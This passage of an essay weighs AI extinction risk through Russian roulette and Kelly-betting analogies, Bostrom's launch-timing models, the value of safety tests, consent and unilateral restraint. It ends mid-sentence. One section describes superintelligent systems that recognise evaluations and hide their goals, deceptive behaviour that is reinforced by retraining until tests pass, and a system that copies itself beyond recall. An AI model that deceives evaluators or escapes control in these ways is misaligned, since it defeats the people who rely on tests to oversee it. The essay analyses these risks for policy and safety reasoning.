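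The LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for stopping now. People who accept a risk of extinction for some benefit will be open to the next offer too, and if they keep accepting, extinction becomes nearly certain. So at some point they have to refuse all further risks. But anyone who plans to refuse later can be talked into waiting a little longer each time, and so never refuses. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette 100 times for a million dollars a round. Raising the prize to a billion wouldn't help, because the chance of surviving all 100 rounds is about one in 83 million.

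The post is right that whoever promotes the next gamble will have much the same arguments as whoever promoted the last. But it doesn't follow that people must refuse every risk. An endless series of gambles need not end in disaster if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first launch carries a 5 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 10 percent. People can also set a limit on total risk now, above zero, and stop when they reach it, though keeping to it would take some discipline.

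The post allows two exceptions. People might reasonably accept the risk if AI reduced other extinction risks by at least as much as it added, or if the alternative were worse than extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship. A commenter developed the first exception, arguing that if success with AI brings lasting safety, humanity plays only one round and the figure of 40 percent is irrelevant. But the same commenter thought that literal extinction from other causes was a remote danger for many decades. If so, launching AI to prevent it isn't urgent, and the commenter wanted people to spend those decades on a global pause and safety research.

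### Why a gambler never stakes everything

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson with a related argument in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). Aaronson's Faust parameter was the risk he would accept in a single gamble. Alexander used the Kelly criterion, a rule that some gamblers and investors use to decide how much of their money to put on a favourable bet.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a gambler with $1,000 can bet on heads at even money. Each dollar bet earns 20 cents on average, so betting everything on every toss gives the highest average winnings. After ten tosses, the gambler has about $6,200 on average, but there is a 99.4 percent chance of having nothing. The average is that high only because of the 0.6 percent chance of ten heads in a row, which would leave the gambler with more than $1 million.

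A Kelly gambler bets a fixed share of whatever money is left. For a bet at even money, the share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

0.6 − 0.4 = 20 percent

A gambler who does this and wins 60 of 100 tosses ends up with about $7,500. A losing streak shrinks the bankroll but leaves something to bet with, and over a long enough run the Kelly gambler is almost sure to finish ahead of anyone who always bets a different share. The right share is below 100 percent unless winning is certain.

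Alexander agrees that technology has been a great bet on the whole and that fear of nuclear power did harm, but he objects to the size of the stake. A nuclear accident destroys part of what a civilisation has, while a technology that could destroy the world puts all of it at risk. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well or badly, they would probably end up rich despite a few accidents. With ten like AI at the same odds, their chance of surviving would be one in 1,024.

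That last number depends on the even odds. At a 5 percent risk each time, the chance of surviving ten such technologies is 60 percent, which is still terrible but much less extreme. Alexander also doesn't propose an absolute rule. He writes that every technology has some risk of destroying the world, and that "it's not that you should never do this".

Several of his readers pointed out that the Kelly criterion maximises expected utility only for someone with log utility. For that person, losing everything is infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, the rule would forbid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, whatever the prize. Jones's planner also has log utility but accepts a 33 percent risk, because Jones gives death a utility of zero instead of minus infinity. The Kelly criterion therefore assumes that no prize can justify a risk of extinction,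 so it can't be used to prove that claim.

Another reader objected that AI research is not one bet. The chess program Stockfish was one bet, ChatGPT was another, and a gambler whose small bets keep winning should make bigger ones. This seems right for systems too weak to kill everyone, since a failure costs a limited amount and teaches people something. It doesn't work for superintelligence, because nobody can launch one that endangers only a tenth of humanity. (One commenter would be much more willing to experiment if people had settled several star systems and could confine the damage to one.)

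One rebuttal is that refusing a technology is the real all-in bet, because refusal makes sense only for someone certain the technology will turn out badly. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but a person who refuses only for now keeps what they have, including the option to launch later.

Part of Alexander's argument does not depend on logarithms. The economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, with a few caveats. Each round is favourable on average. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the average is about 1.2 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is 0.12 percent. Someone who judges each launch separately by its average result will keep accepting until one of them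 kills everyone. Since people can't reduce the stake, they have to reduce the number of rounds or the risk in each.

### What survivors learn

The 40 percent figure assumes that the player spins the cylinder before every shot. If the player instead draws one gun at random from a crate in which one revolver in 20 is fully loaded and the rest are empty, the first shot carries the same 5 percent risk, but a player who survives it knows the gun is empty and can keep firing it without risk.

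The first nuclear test was a gamble of this kind. Some people wondered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as the LessWrong post mentions. The answer depended on physics that is the same for every bomb, so one explosion that didn't ignite the atmosphere was strong evidence that the next one of similar size wouldn't either.

The table compares four guns that are equally dangerous in the first round.

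| Gun | Risk in round 1 | Risk in round 10, for a survivor | Total risk over 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round in 20 chambers, spun before every shot | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Equal chance of a harmless gun and one that kills in a tenth of rounds | 5% | 2.8% | 33% |
| One gun from the crate, used every time | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| A new gun each time, one percentage point more dangerous than the last | 5% | 14% | 63% |

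If the safety of AI depends on one unknown fact, such as whether today's training methods are reliable, surviving the early rounds is some evidence of safety. Optimists can point out that developers have released one powerful system after another and humanity has survived.

How good this news is depends on what a bad system would have done. A weak system with dangerous goals can't kill everyone, so people would have survived it either way. Someone who was 5 percent sure that the training methods produce dangerous goals should still be 5 percent sure after a hundred harmless releases, if none of those systems was strong enough to act on such goals. (Researchers can still learn something by studying how the weak systems behave, which is a different kind of evidence from survival.)

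Surviving one round can mean that the next is more dangerous. If nobody spins the cylinder again between shots, the risk rises from one in six to one in five, then one in four, until the sixth shot is certain to kill. AI development would resemble this game if systems become dangerous at some unknown level of ability and developers keep building more capable ones. Each safe step would leave fewer steps at which the danger could begin.

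Existing company ratings are consistent with later rounds being more dangerous. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would autonomously take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", although it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It also lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. These are a company's judgements about its own products, and one step on a verbal scale is weak evidence of a trend. Even so, ten years of harmless AI should not count as ten safe pulls of the same trigger, because the danger may change as models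 grow.

### How long to wait

Optimists reply that AI development is gradual, so developers can watch each system, fix what goes wrong and stop if the warning signs get worse. Aaronson finds it entirely plausible that AI will transform civilisation as a set of tools that can no more plot against people than a search bar can. AI safety would then resemble aviation safety or cybersecurity, where engineers learn from failures that most people survive. Bostrom also doubts that there will be one clear moment of launch, and thinks there may instead be a continuous process of advances and deployments. He models a single launch because it makes the trade-offs easier to see.

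His models give the best time to launch for people who want to live as long as possible. The basic version resembles Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, but replaces extinction from other causes with people's own deaths. It assumes that a successful launch brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years and that every year counts equally.

| Yearly cut in the launch risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
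|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9 years | wait 16 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.8 years |
| 90% | wait 8 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14 years where this one has 31, but his formula gives 31.)

At a 5 percent risk, people should either launch at once or wait less than nine months. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If research is fast, it soon removes most of the risk. If it is very slow, too many people die of old age while waiting for a small reduction in risk.

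Other assumptions can change these results greatly. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait for a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is again the best choice.

Bostrom supports waiting, but even a wait of the best length can leave a high risk at launch. He reports the remaining risk for a version of his model that includes discounting, a better life and a lower value for each extra year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch when it reaches 17.9 percent, slightly above the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette. If it starts at 95 percent, they should launch at 21.6 percent. The remaining risk drops to about 4 percent only when research halves the risk every year.

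### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In his more detailed models, Bostrom distinguishes between the periods before and after a launchable system exists. Before it exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the system itself, they can examine it in closed conditions, look for failures and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

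In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25 percent for the following year, at 5 percent for five more years and at 2 percent after that. A 20 percent launch risk would fall like this:

- After 3.6 months: 13.9 percent
- After 1.3 years: 10.5 percent
- After 6.3 years: 8.1 percent

The first 16 months remove almost half of the initial risk, and the next five years remove less than an eighth of it. So a year's pause once the system is finished is worth much more than a year's delay at any other time. In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months at a 5 percent risk, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more.

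Bostrom also considers what people should do if they can speed up the work needed before a system can be launched. If a launchable system is five years away, the risk is 20 percent, and safety research currently cuts it by 5 percent a year, the best plan is to build the system immediately and spend 1.3 years making it safer. This brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should quickly reach the point where they can launch, then be ready to slow down.

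The recommended pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows down at those points, so they are less informative than they look. If the windfall lasted five years, the best pause would be longer, and if researchers learned nothing special from the finished system, there would be no reason to hurry towards it. The windfall is plausible, since engineers learn more from a prototype than from a drawing. But the rates of progress are assumptions, and no one has yet worked with a superintelligence.

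### What a test is worth

A pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this separately, assuming that the true risk when the system first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

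Even these weak tests help in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. In one, they lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent and delay the launch by a year and a half. In another, they raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent but bring the launch forward by two years. Tests can raise the risk because people who see a system pass repeatedly stop waiting sooner, and in this model the time saved outweighs the added risk for them. The overall gains are small, at most 3.6 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

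A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what makes a test valuable. Suppose a new system carries a launch risk of either 1 percent or 20 percent, and both are equally likely. The average risk is 10.5 percent. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous systems and 10 percent of the safer ones, and the developer launches only if the system passes. The chance of disaster is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1% ≈ 2.5 percent

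The test removes about three-quarters of the risk, but 45 percent of systems fail it and don't launch, including a tenth of the safer ones. A system that fails has an average risk of 17.9 percent, so its developer would be choosing between stopping and taking a greater risk than in Russian roulette.

The delay from testing and repairs is reasonable even on the optimists' terms. Suppose every failed test led to ten years of repairs, after which the system launched with a 1 percent risk. The total chance of disaster would be 2.9 percent, and the average delay would be four and a half years. If each year of delay loses as many lives as 0.78 percentage points of extinction risk, the average delay is equivalent to 3.5 points, less than half of the 7.6 points that the test and repairs remove.

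Now suppose dangerous systems pass 90 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is

0.5 × 0.9 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1% ≈ 9.5 percent

Safer systems pass just as often as more dangerous ones, so the average risk among systems that pass is still 10.5 percent, as with the guns in the crate. The overall chance of disaster falls by one percentage point only because a tenth of all systems fail at random and are not released.

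The first test loses much of its value if the developer doesn't act on the result. A developer who overrides half of the failures runs a 6.5 percent risk of disaster. The test also loses value if the developer adjusts the system after each failure and retests it without fixing the real problem. If a dangerous system has an independent 20 percent chance of passing each time, it has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five tries. Bostrom's decision-makers avoid this mistake because they remember earlier failures and count them against the system.

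### Systems that behave well during tests

In Bostrom's model, a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test. That may not hold for a superintelligence that can recognise when it is being tested.

Amodei has described the systems he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said on a podcast that "we would know it" if one existed. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its goals, or even how intelligent it is. He adds that a growing body of research, including some by Anthropic, indicates that present systems are beginning to have this kind of awareness. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

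In a 2023 comment under Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a reason to doubt the scenario. It requires an AI that behaves perfectly until the moment it takes over, and he wrote that modern AI systems can't do anything perfectly. They still mislabelled pictures more than ten years after the breakthrough in image recognition. If deception is like other skills, early systems should be bad at it, and researchers should catch some of them. This is a good reason to expect warning signs, but the signs may stop. An AI could get better at deceiving with practice, or researchers could train it after each failure until the failures stop. Either way, it could become convincing without ever becoming safe, so developers might have only a limited time to take the signs seriously.

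The independent evaluator METR has examined whether present methods at Anthropic would detect a higher risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

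In terms of the example, METR could not tell whether Anthropic has the test that cuts the risk to 2.5 percent or the one that leaves it at 9.5 percent. METR's main reason for reassurance will also stop applying as the models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

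### Whether anyone would stop

Even an excellent test protects people only if someone acts on the result. Bostrom calls this crucial and writes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the tests change their plans.

A developer has strong reasons not to stop. It has already spent the money, customers are waiting, and Russell says investors might fire a chief executive who stopped alone. A failed test can also be disputed. In the example, one failure in nine is a false alarm, so a chief executive who wants to launch can always claim that this is one of them. The developer is probably the wrong party to decide whether that claim is right.

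Anthropic's policy includes thresholds meant to give early warning, including one for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. This is hard to call a broken promise, because people can disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed it. But that also makes such thresholds hard to rely on, since developers may pass a disputed one without having to stop, whereas it is clear when a revolver has fired. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report. An update can make a rule stricter or clearer, but a company that writes its own rules can also relax them when they become inconvenient.

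Outsiders can't easily check such decisions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, and publishing the details might well make the race more dangerous. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's word about evidence that, according to METR, often had several plausible interpretations.

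Developers can also lose the option to stop. People can recall a faulty car, but they may not be able to recall a system that outthinks them and has copied itself elsewhere. Bostrom's plan relies on a safe interval between building a superintelligence and releasing it, and that interval may not exist. Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use, and it counts some of the internal threats as irreversible. Delaying release gives little protection if the system can cause a catastrophe before then. Researchers could restrict the system more tightly while they study it, but the restrictions would also limit how much it could help them, and that help is one reason to expect a windfall.

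So the optimists' reply holds only if tests can distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, and if someone with the power to stop a launch does so when the tests show danger. If either condition fails, gradual development gives people more time to observe the risk but does little to reduce it.

### Stopping first

Critics can use the same reasoning to argue for stopping now. A society that waits can still launch next year, after it has learned more, but it can do nothing after a failed launch. Stopping first keeps more choices open than going ahead with a promise to stop later, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning in time.

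Optimists answer that a pause can be hard to end. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become what he calls a "permaban", or that governments might keep extending it without ever making it permanent. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off because the water is cold, though it will be just as cold a minute later. The delays could continue even if everyone were perfectly consistent. The people in charge will rarely be very old or very sick, so they can wait. By the time they can't, younger people with their own reasons for delay will have replaced them.

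A commenter on LessWrong suspected that Bostrom's own models would recommend endless delay. If they recommend a three-year wait today, they should recommend another three years when run again next year, because the people alive then will be in the same position. This would be true if safety research had stalled. But as long as the risk keeps falling, the remaining wait gets shorter, so the danger of endless delay comes from politics rather than the arithmetic. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, for example, the best wait is 9.4 years now and 8.4 years next year.

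The harm from a permanent ban depends on whose interests count. In Bostrom's basic model, a ban takes 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life from the average person, almost as much as extinction would. Suppose launching now carries a 10.5 percent risk of extinction and a pause has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent. Even if nobody died during the pause, it would have to bring the risk below 0.9 percent to be worthwhile. If the chance of the pause becoming permanent were 1 percent, lowering the risk to 9.6 percent would be enough. Supporters of a pause therefore have good reason to say in advance what would end it.

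On the impersonal view, a lasting ban is much less bad than extinction, provided humanity can survive other dangers. Later generations could repeal the ban. Opponents of nuclear power may have held it back for decades, as Alexander complains, but people can still build reactors.

Bostrom gives other ways a pause might waste the option it was supposed to protect. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause that never happens and no disaster follows, the public may stop believing them. And if work on chips and algorithms continues while large training runs stop, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump to systems far beyond anything people have experience with, which would make the later launch more dangerous than the one they postponed.

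A pause that also covered chips and algorithms would avoid the jump, but it would be harder to enforce. A pause that begins close to the dangerous stage would be less likely to seem pointless, but it relies on people recognising that stage, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggests they may not. Critics who distrust the tests think it is safer to stop too early than to count on stopping just in time. Bostrom accepts much of their case for a pause and disagrees mainly about when it should start. He also thinks that competition would probably prevent endless postponement. Critics will find that less comforting, since competition could also cut short a useful pause.

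## Gambling with other people's lives and the question of consent

Any calculation of the best time to launch superintelligence assumes that somebody has the right to choose the date. That right is hardly an issue in ordinary Russian roulette, because the player risks only their own life. Playing for money may be stupid, and friends should try to stop it, but a player with no family wrongs nobody else by losing. Russell objects that AI companies are playing with everyone's lives without asking permission.

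A bigger prize doesn't answer that complaint. Suppose a man fires a gun with one round in 100 chambers at a sleeping stranger, then leaves $10 million on the bedside table. By the acceptance rule, only about 6 percent more consumption offsets a 1 percent risk of death, so the stranger would probably have done well to agree. The man still did something terrible, because the stranger might have refused despite having a good reason to accept.

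Bostrom's surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon who is sure that a bypass would give a patient many more years still needs the patient's agreement, and the patient may refuse for reasons the surgeon finds silly. When a critic raised this, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it, but he did not say who should decide for humanity.

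Doctors operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die before waking, because they presume she would agree. This presumption covers only patients who can't answer. An optimist about AI might extend it to eight billion people because nobody can talk to them all, but most of them can answer, and some have already said no.

### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try and jump the gap. It would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger declines. If each person has 40 years left, the jump costs them 146 days of life on average:

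0.01 × 40 × 365 = 146

Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, and lists three differences. Nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster. The benefits and possible losses from AI are both vastly larger. And the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

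The second difference is less clear than he suggests, because a larger benefit can make a jump reasonable. If one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal, she may be right to want the driver to try it. The other two may be just as right to refuse. The third difference holds whatever the numbers are. (OpenAI released GPT-5 and humanity survived, but a safe landing wouldn't excuse a driver who hadn't asked.)

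Häggström would ignore a one in 10³⁰ chance that a model ends civilisation, because he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't declare that risk forbidden on this calculation alone, because of worries like Pascal's mugging. He doesn't disclose his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy anything.

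He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the 35th.

### Asking everyone, or asking a majority

In medicine, informed consent means that patients understand the proposed treatment and its risks, and are free to refuse. The requirement of understanding is hard to meet for superintelligence because developers can't tell anyone the odds, but patients do volunteer for experimental treatments without knowing the odds.

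The freedom to refuse raises more problems. If one person in a billion objected, eight people could stop the launch. Around two billion people are under 15 and would need someone else to answer for them. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people rich. He also cites the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 that anything weaker than a veto isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

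So Häggström gives up the medical standard and asks for the democratic consent of the whole population. That would require well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns. In August 2025, he thought the world had neither. He adds that consent matters even if nobody dies, because a successful superintelligence would still transform work and the rest of society. In his 2026 critique of Bostrom, he sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population". He says requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which "even I might say is a bit much".

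His compromise is sensible, but it shifts the argument from consent to legitimacy. A majority can make a decision legitimate, as it does for taxes and sometimes for wars, but it can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes. If three of the five patients in a ward vote for surgery, the surgeon still can't operate on the other two. Losing voters usually accept being outvoted partly because they can win a later vote, and there would be no later vote after a failed launch.

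Under the compromise, someone who objects only that companies haven't asked for consent would also have to accept a launch that most of the world approved, even at a 10 percent risk of extinction. Many critics surely wouldn't, because they think the risk itself is too high and that the lack of consent makes a bad gamble worse.

### Risks that people already impose on each other

Drivers endanger pedestrians, aircraft fly over houses, and power stations pollute the air of people who never agreed to live near them. If everybody had a right not to face any risk from others, hardly anyone could do anything. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the "problem of paralysis" in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012). Allowing every risk whose total benefits exceed its total costs would avoid paralysis, but it would also let some people get rich by endangering others. Hayenhjelm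 and Wolff survey attempts to find a middle way and conclude that new risks to huge numbers of people, such as climate change, are especially hard for these approaches to handle. Superintelligence is an even harder case than climate change.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked when putting someone at risk violates their rights. Killing someone violates their rights, but he could find no natural threshold below which a risk of killing them does not. He considered allowing risky acts as long as the person taking the risk compensates any victims, but nobody can compensate the dead, and people who might be killed would live in fear.

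Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, a pedestrian can accept the danger from lorries because they bring her food, and perhaps because she drives too. This literature suggests four conditions to test AI development against: the risk is small, those exposed share the benefits, the practice is fair, and victims receive compensation.

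Whether AI development imposes much more risk than driving depends on whose estimate is right. Traffic kills more than a million people a year, which gives an average person close to a 1 percent chance of dying on the roads over a lifetime. A 5 percent extinction risk is about five times that. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01 percent is less than the risk from a single year of traffic, and someone who believes it can reasonably think that developers no more need everyone's permission than drivers do. Pointing to AI's potential benefits therefore doesn't answer the objection about consent, but a low enough risk could.

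The benefits of AI might be widely shared. A cure for cancer could help a farmer in Malawi as well as a shareholder in California, and few dangerous factories offer their neighbours as much. But nobody has guaranteed the farmer a share, and both face the same risk. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory".

The third condition is harder for developers to meet. On the roads, millions of people endanger one another, and voters can have the speed limit lowered. With superintelligence, a few thousand people create a danger for eight billion, who can't create a comparable one in return. Developers can correctly say that they and their children face the same risk as everyone else, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke. Sharing the risk gives them a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them permission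 to impose it on others, just as endangering himself doesn't give a drunk driver the right to drive.

Developers could not compensate people after an extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. They could pay in advance, but the value of a statistical life puts the price of a 5 percent risk of death at $500,000 per person. At that rate, they would owe Americans alone about $170 trillion, more than five times the country's yearly output. An optimist can reply that everyone would be paid from the wealth a successful superintelligence creates, and that money is useless to the dead anyway. That would be fair compensation if the payment were certain to follow success, but at present it is a forecast by the people who want to take the risk.

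### The people who never agreed to wait

If governments delay superintelligence by ten years, an 85-year-old woman with heart failure will almost certainly die before it arrives, and she too can object that nobody asked for her consent. It seems unfair to require unanimous consent for launching but none for waiting. But humanity has to either launch or wait, and requiring unanimous consent for both would forbid both.

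In Bostrom's account, poor people should generally want an early launch, as old and sick people should. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, although this gap is smaller than the gap in life expectancy because poor countries have younger populations.

Many theories of fairness give extra weight to whoever is worst off, so Bostrom asks how length of life should count in deciding who that is. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, old people get extra weight, which favours an earlier launch date. If they are those who have lived the fewest years so far, children get the extra weight, which favours a later date. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let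 either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived less.

He prefers to count a person's total lifespan, past and future, which gives the two an equal claim. If medicine keeps improving at its recent rate, he expects people who are now about 80 to have the shortest total lives in rich countries, because younger people will benefit from decades of further progress. So this measure also tends to favour an earlier launch in those countries. He says the effect isn't obvious in poor countries, where many children still die in infancy.

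The example leaves out what makes a launch controversial. Both patients want the same treatment, and giving it to one doesn't risk making the other die sooner. A launch is more like a treatment for the grandmother that might also kill her grandson. The same risk can be a good gamble for her and a terrible one for him. A planner who adds up interests can weigh her gain against his loss, but a doctor who needs his consent can't, however ill she is.

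Critics can add that disease kills the 85-year-old woman, while a failed AI launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades. Few people think a patient who needs a kidney may take one from a stranger, and it would be odd if she could instead impose a 5 percent risk of death on the stranger to save herself.

This argument works well against the idea that developers owe it to her to launch. It works less well as a defense of a government ban, since someone who holds back a drowning man's rescuer does more than fail to help. But it is acceptable to stop a rescuer whose boat is likely to run over other swimmers, and whether AI is such a case again depends on the odds.

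Nozick argued that people who forbid a dangerous activity for their own safety should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic who is not allowed to drive. Extended to the old and the sick who would have benefited from superintelligence, this principle suggests that a society that chooses to wait owes them a serious effort to find cures by safer means. This is another reason for a ban to exempt medical AI, and supporters of a long pause should probably also offer to pay for more medical research.

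### What people say they would accept

People would not necessarily agree to what is in their interests. As Bostrom notes, they also disagree about how risky AI is, and some may want to develop it quickly for profit or influence.

Most polls measure how worried people are about AI rather than whether they would accept its risks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but someone who is concerned can still think the benefits are worth the risk. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, asked 1,413 adults in October 2025 whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. A quarter said yes, and the share was highest, at 32 percent, among people aged 25 to 34. Young adults also have more years to lose than most, but the question didn't measure whether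 they would accept the risk.

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians did ask about acceptable risk. The psychologist Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the questions and results:

| What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| A 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | half would not accept it |
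| A ten-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | a majority would support it |
| How safe AI systems should be | 94% want at least the standard of commercial aviation |

The first result implies a much lower acceptable risk than Bostrom's simplest formula, which allows up to 33 percent for 20 extra years of life. Half of these Australians rejected a 1 percent risk even when the reward included a solution to climate change. They may value distant years less, or doubt that anyone could deliver them. They may also have been unwilling to gamble with other people's lives. A survey could test this by asking the same people what risk they would accept for the same reward if only their own life were at stake.

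The result is also awkward for critics. Häggström guessed that the average person would find even a 1 percent risk absurd in return for a life of 1,000 years. Here the reward was only 20 years and a stable climate, yet about half the sample didn't refuse. With 933 respondents, the margin of error is around three percentage points, so the survey shows no clear majority either way. It does show that, at least in Australia, this offer lacks the solid majority Häggström asks for. Some who accepted may also have taken "catastrophic" to mean a disaster that most people survive.

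The support for a ten-year delay conflicts with the optimists' arithmetic. At 0.78 percentage points a year, ten years of ordinary deaths equal 7.8 points of extinction risk, and the delay removes only 4.5. But if AI would prevent just half of ordinary deaths, the loss from waiting falls to 3.9 points, and the 80 percent who support the delay are right even by the optimists' standard. Noetel's description of the survey question doesn't mention the people who would die while waiting. Support might be lower if the question mentioned them, and a fair request for consent would have to.

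Australians are also a poor sample of the world's population. They are rich and live long, so on Jones's and Bostrom's reasoning they have less to gain from a launch than most people. A survey in a country where many die at 55 could give quite different results, and a world majority would depend much more on such countries than on Australia.

Informed elections on AI risk also seemed far off in mid-2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken that May and June. Although 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. That was before Coxon's resignation put extinction risk in the headlines, so AI may rank higher now. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September Americans wanted to slow AI development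 but not stop it, which is neither consent to a race nor a mandate for a permanent ban.

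## Many revolvers and restraint while rivals keep playing

A developer's managers could accept that they have no right to gamble with eight billion lives and still ask whether quitting would protect anyone. If five companies hold revolvers to the same head and one puts its revolver down, the other four can still fire. Unilateral restraint, in which one developer or country slows or stops while its rivals continue, might therefore be a large sacrifice that saves nobody.

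Developers make this argument themselves. Elon Musk once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then founded an AI company. In June 2025 he explained that "it's happening whether I do it or not". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes both remarks. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

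These statements mix the claim that one company stopping alone wouldn't help with the claim that no company can afford to stop. Russell's report that company heads want to disarm but would lose their jobs if they did supports only the second claim. Whether a company can afford to stop doesn't determine whether stopping would help, since a company might go bankrupt by stopping and still make everyone safer.

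### Three ways to arrange the revolvers

Whether stopping alone helps depends on how the developers' risks are connected. All the numbers here are illustrative.

In the simplest case, five developers each launch a superintelligence with an independent 5 percent risk of killing everyone. The total risk is

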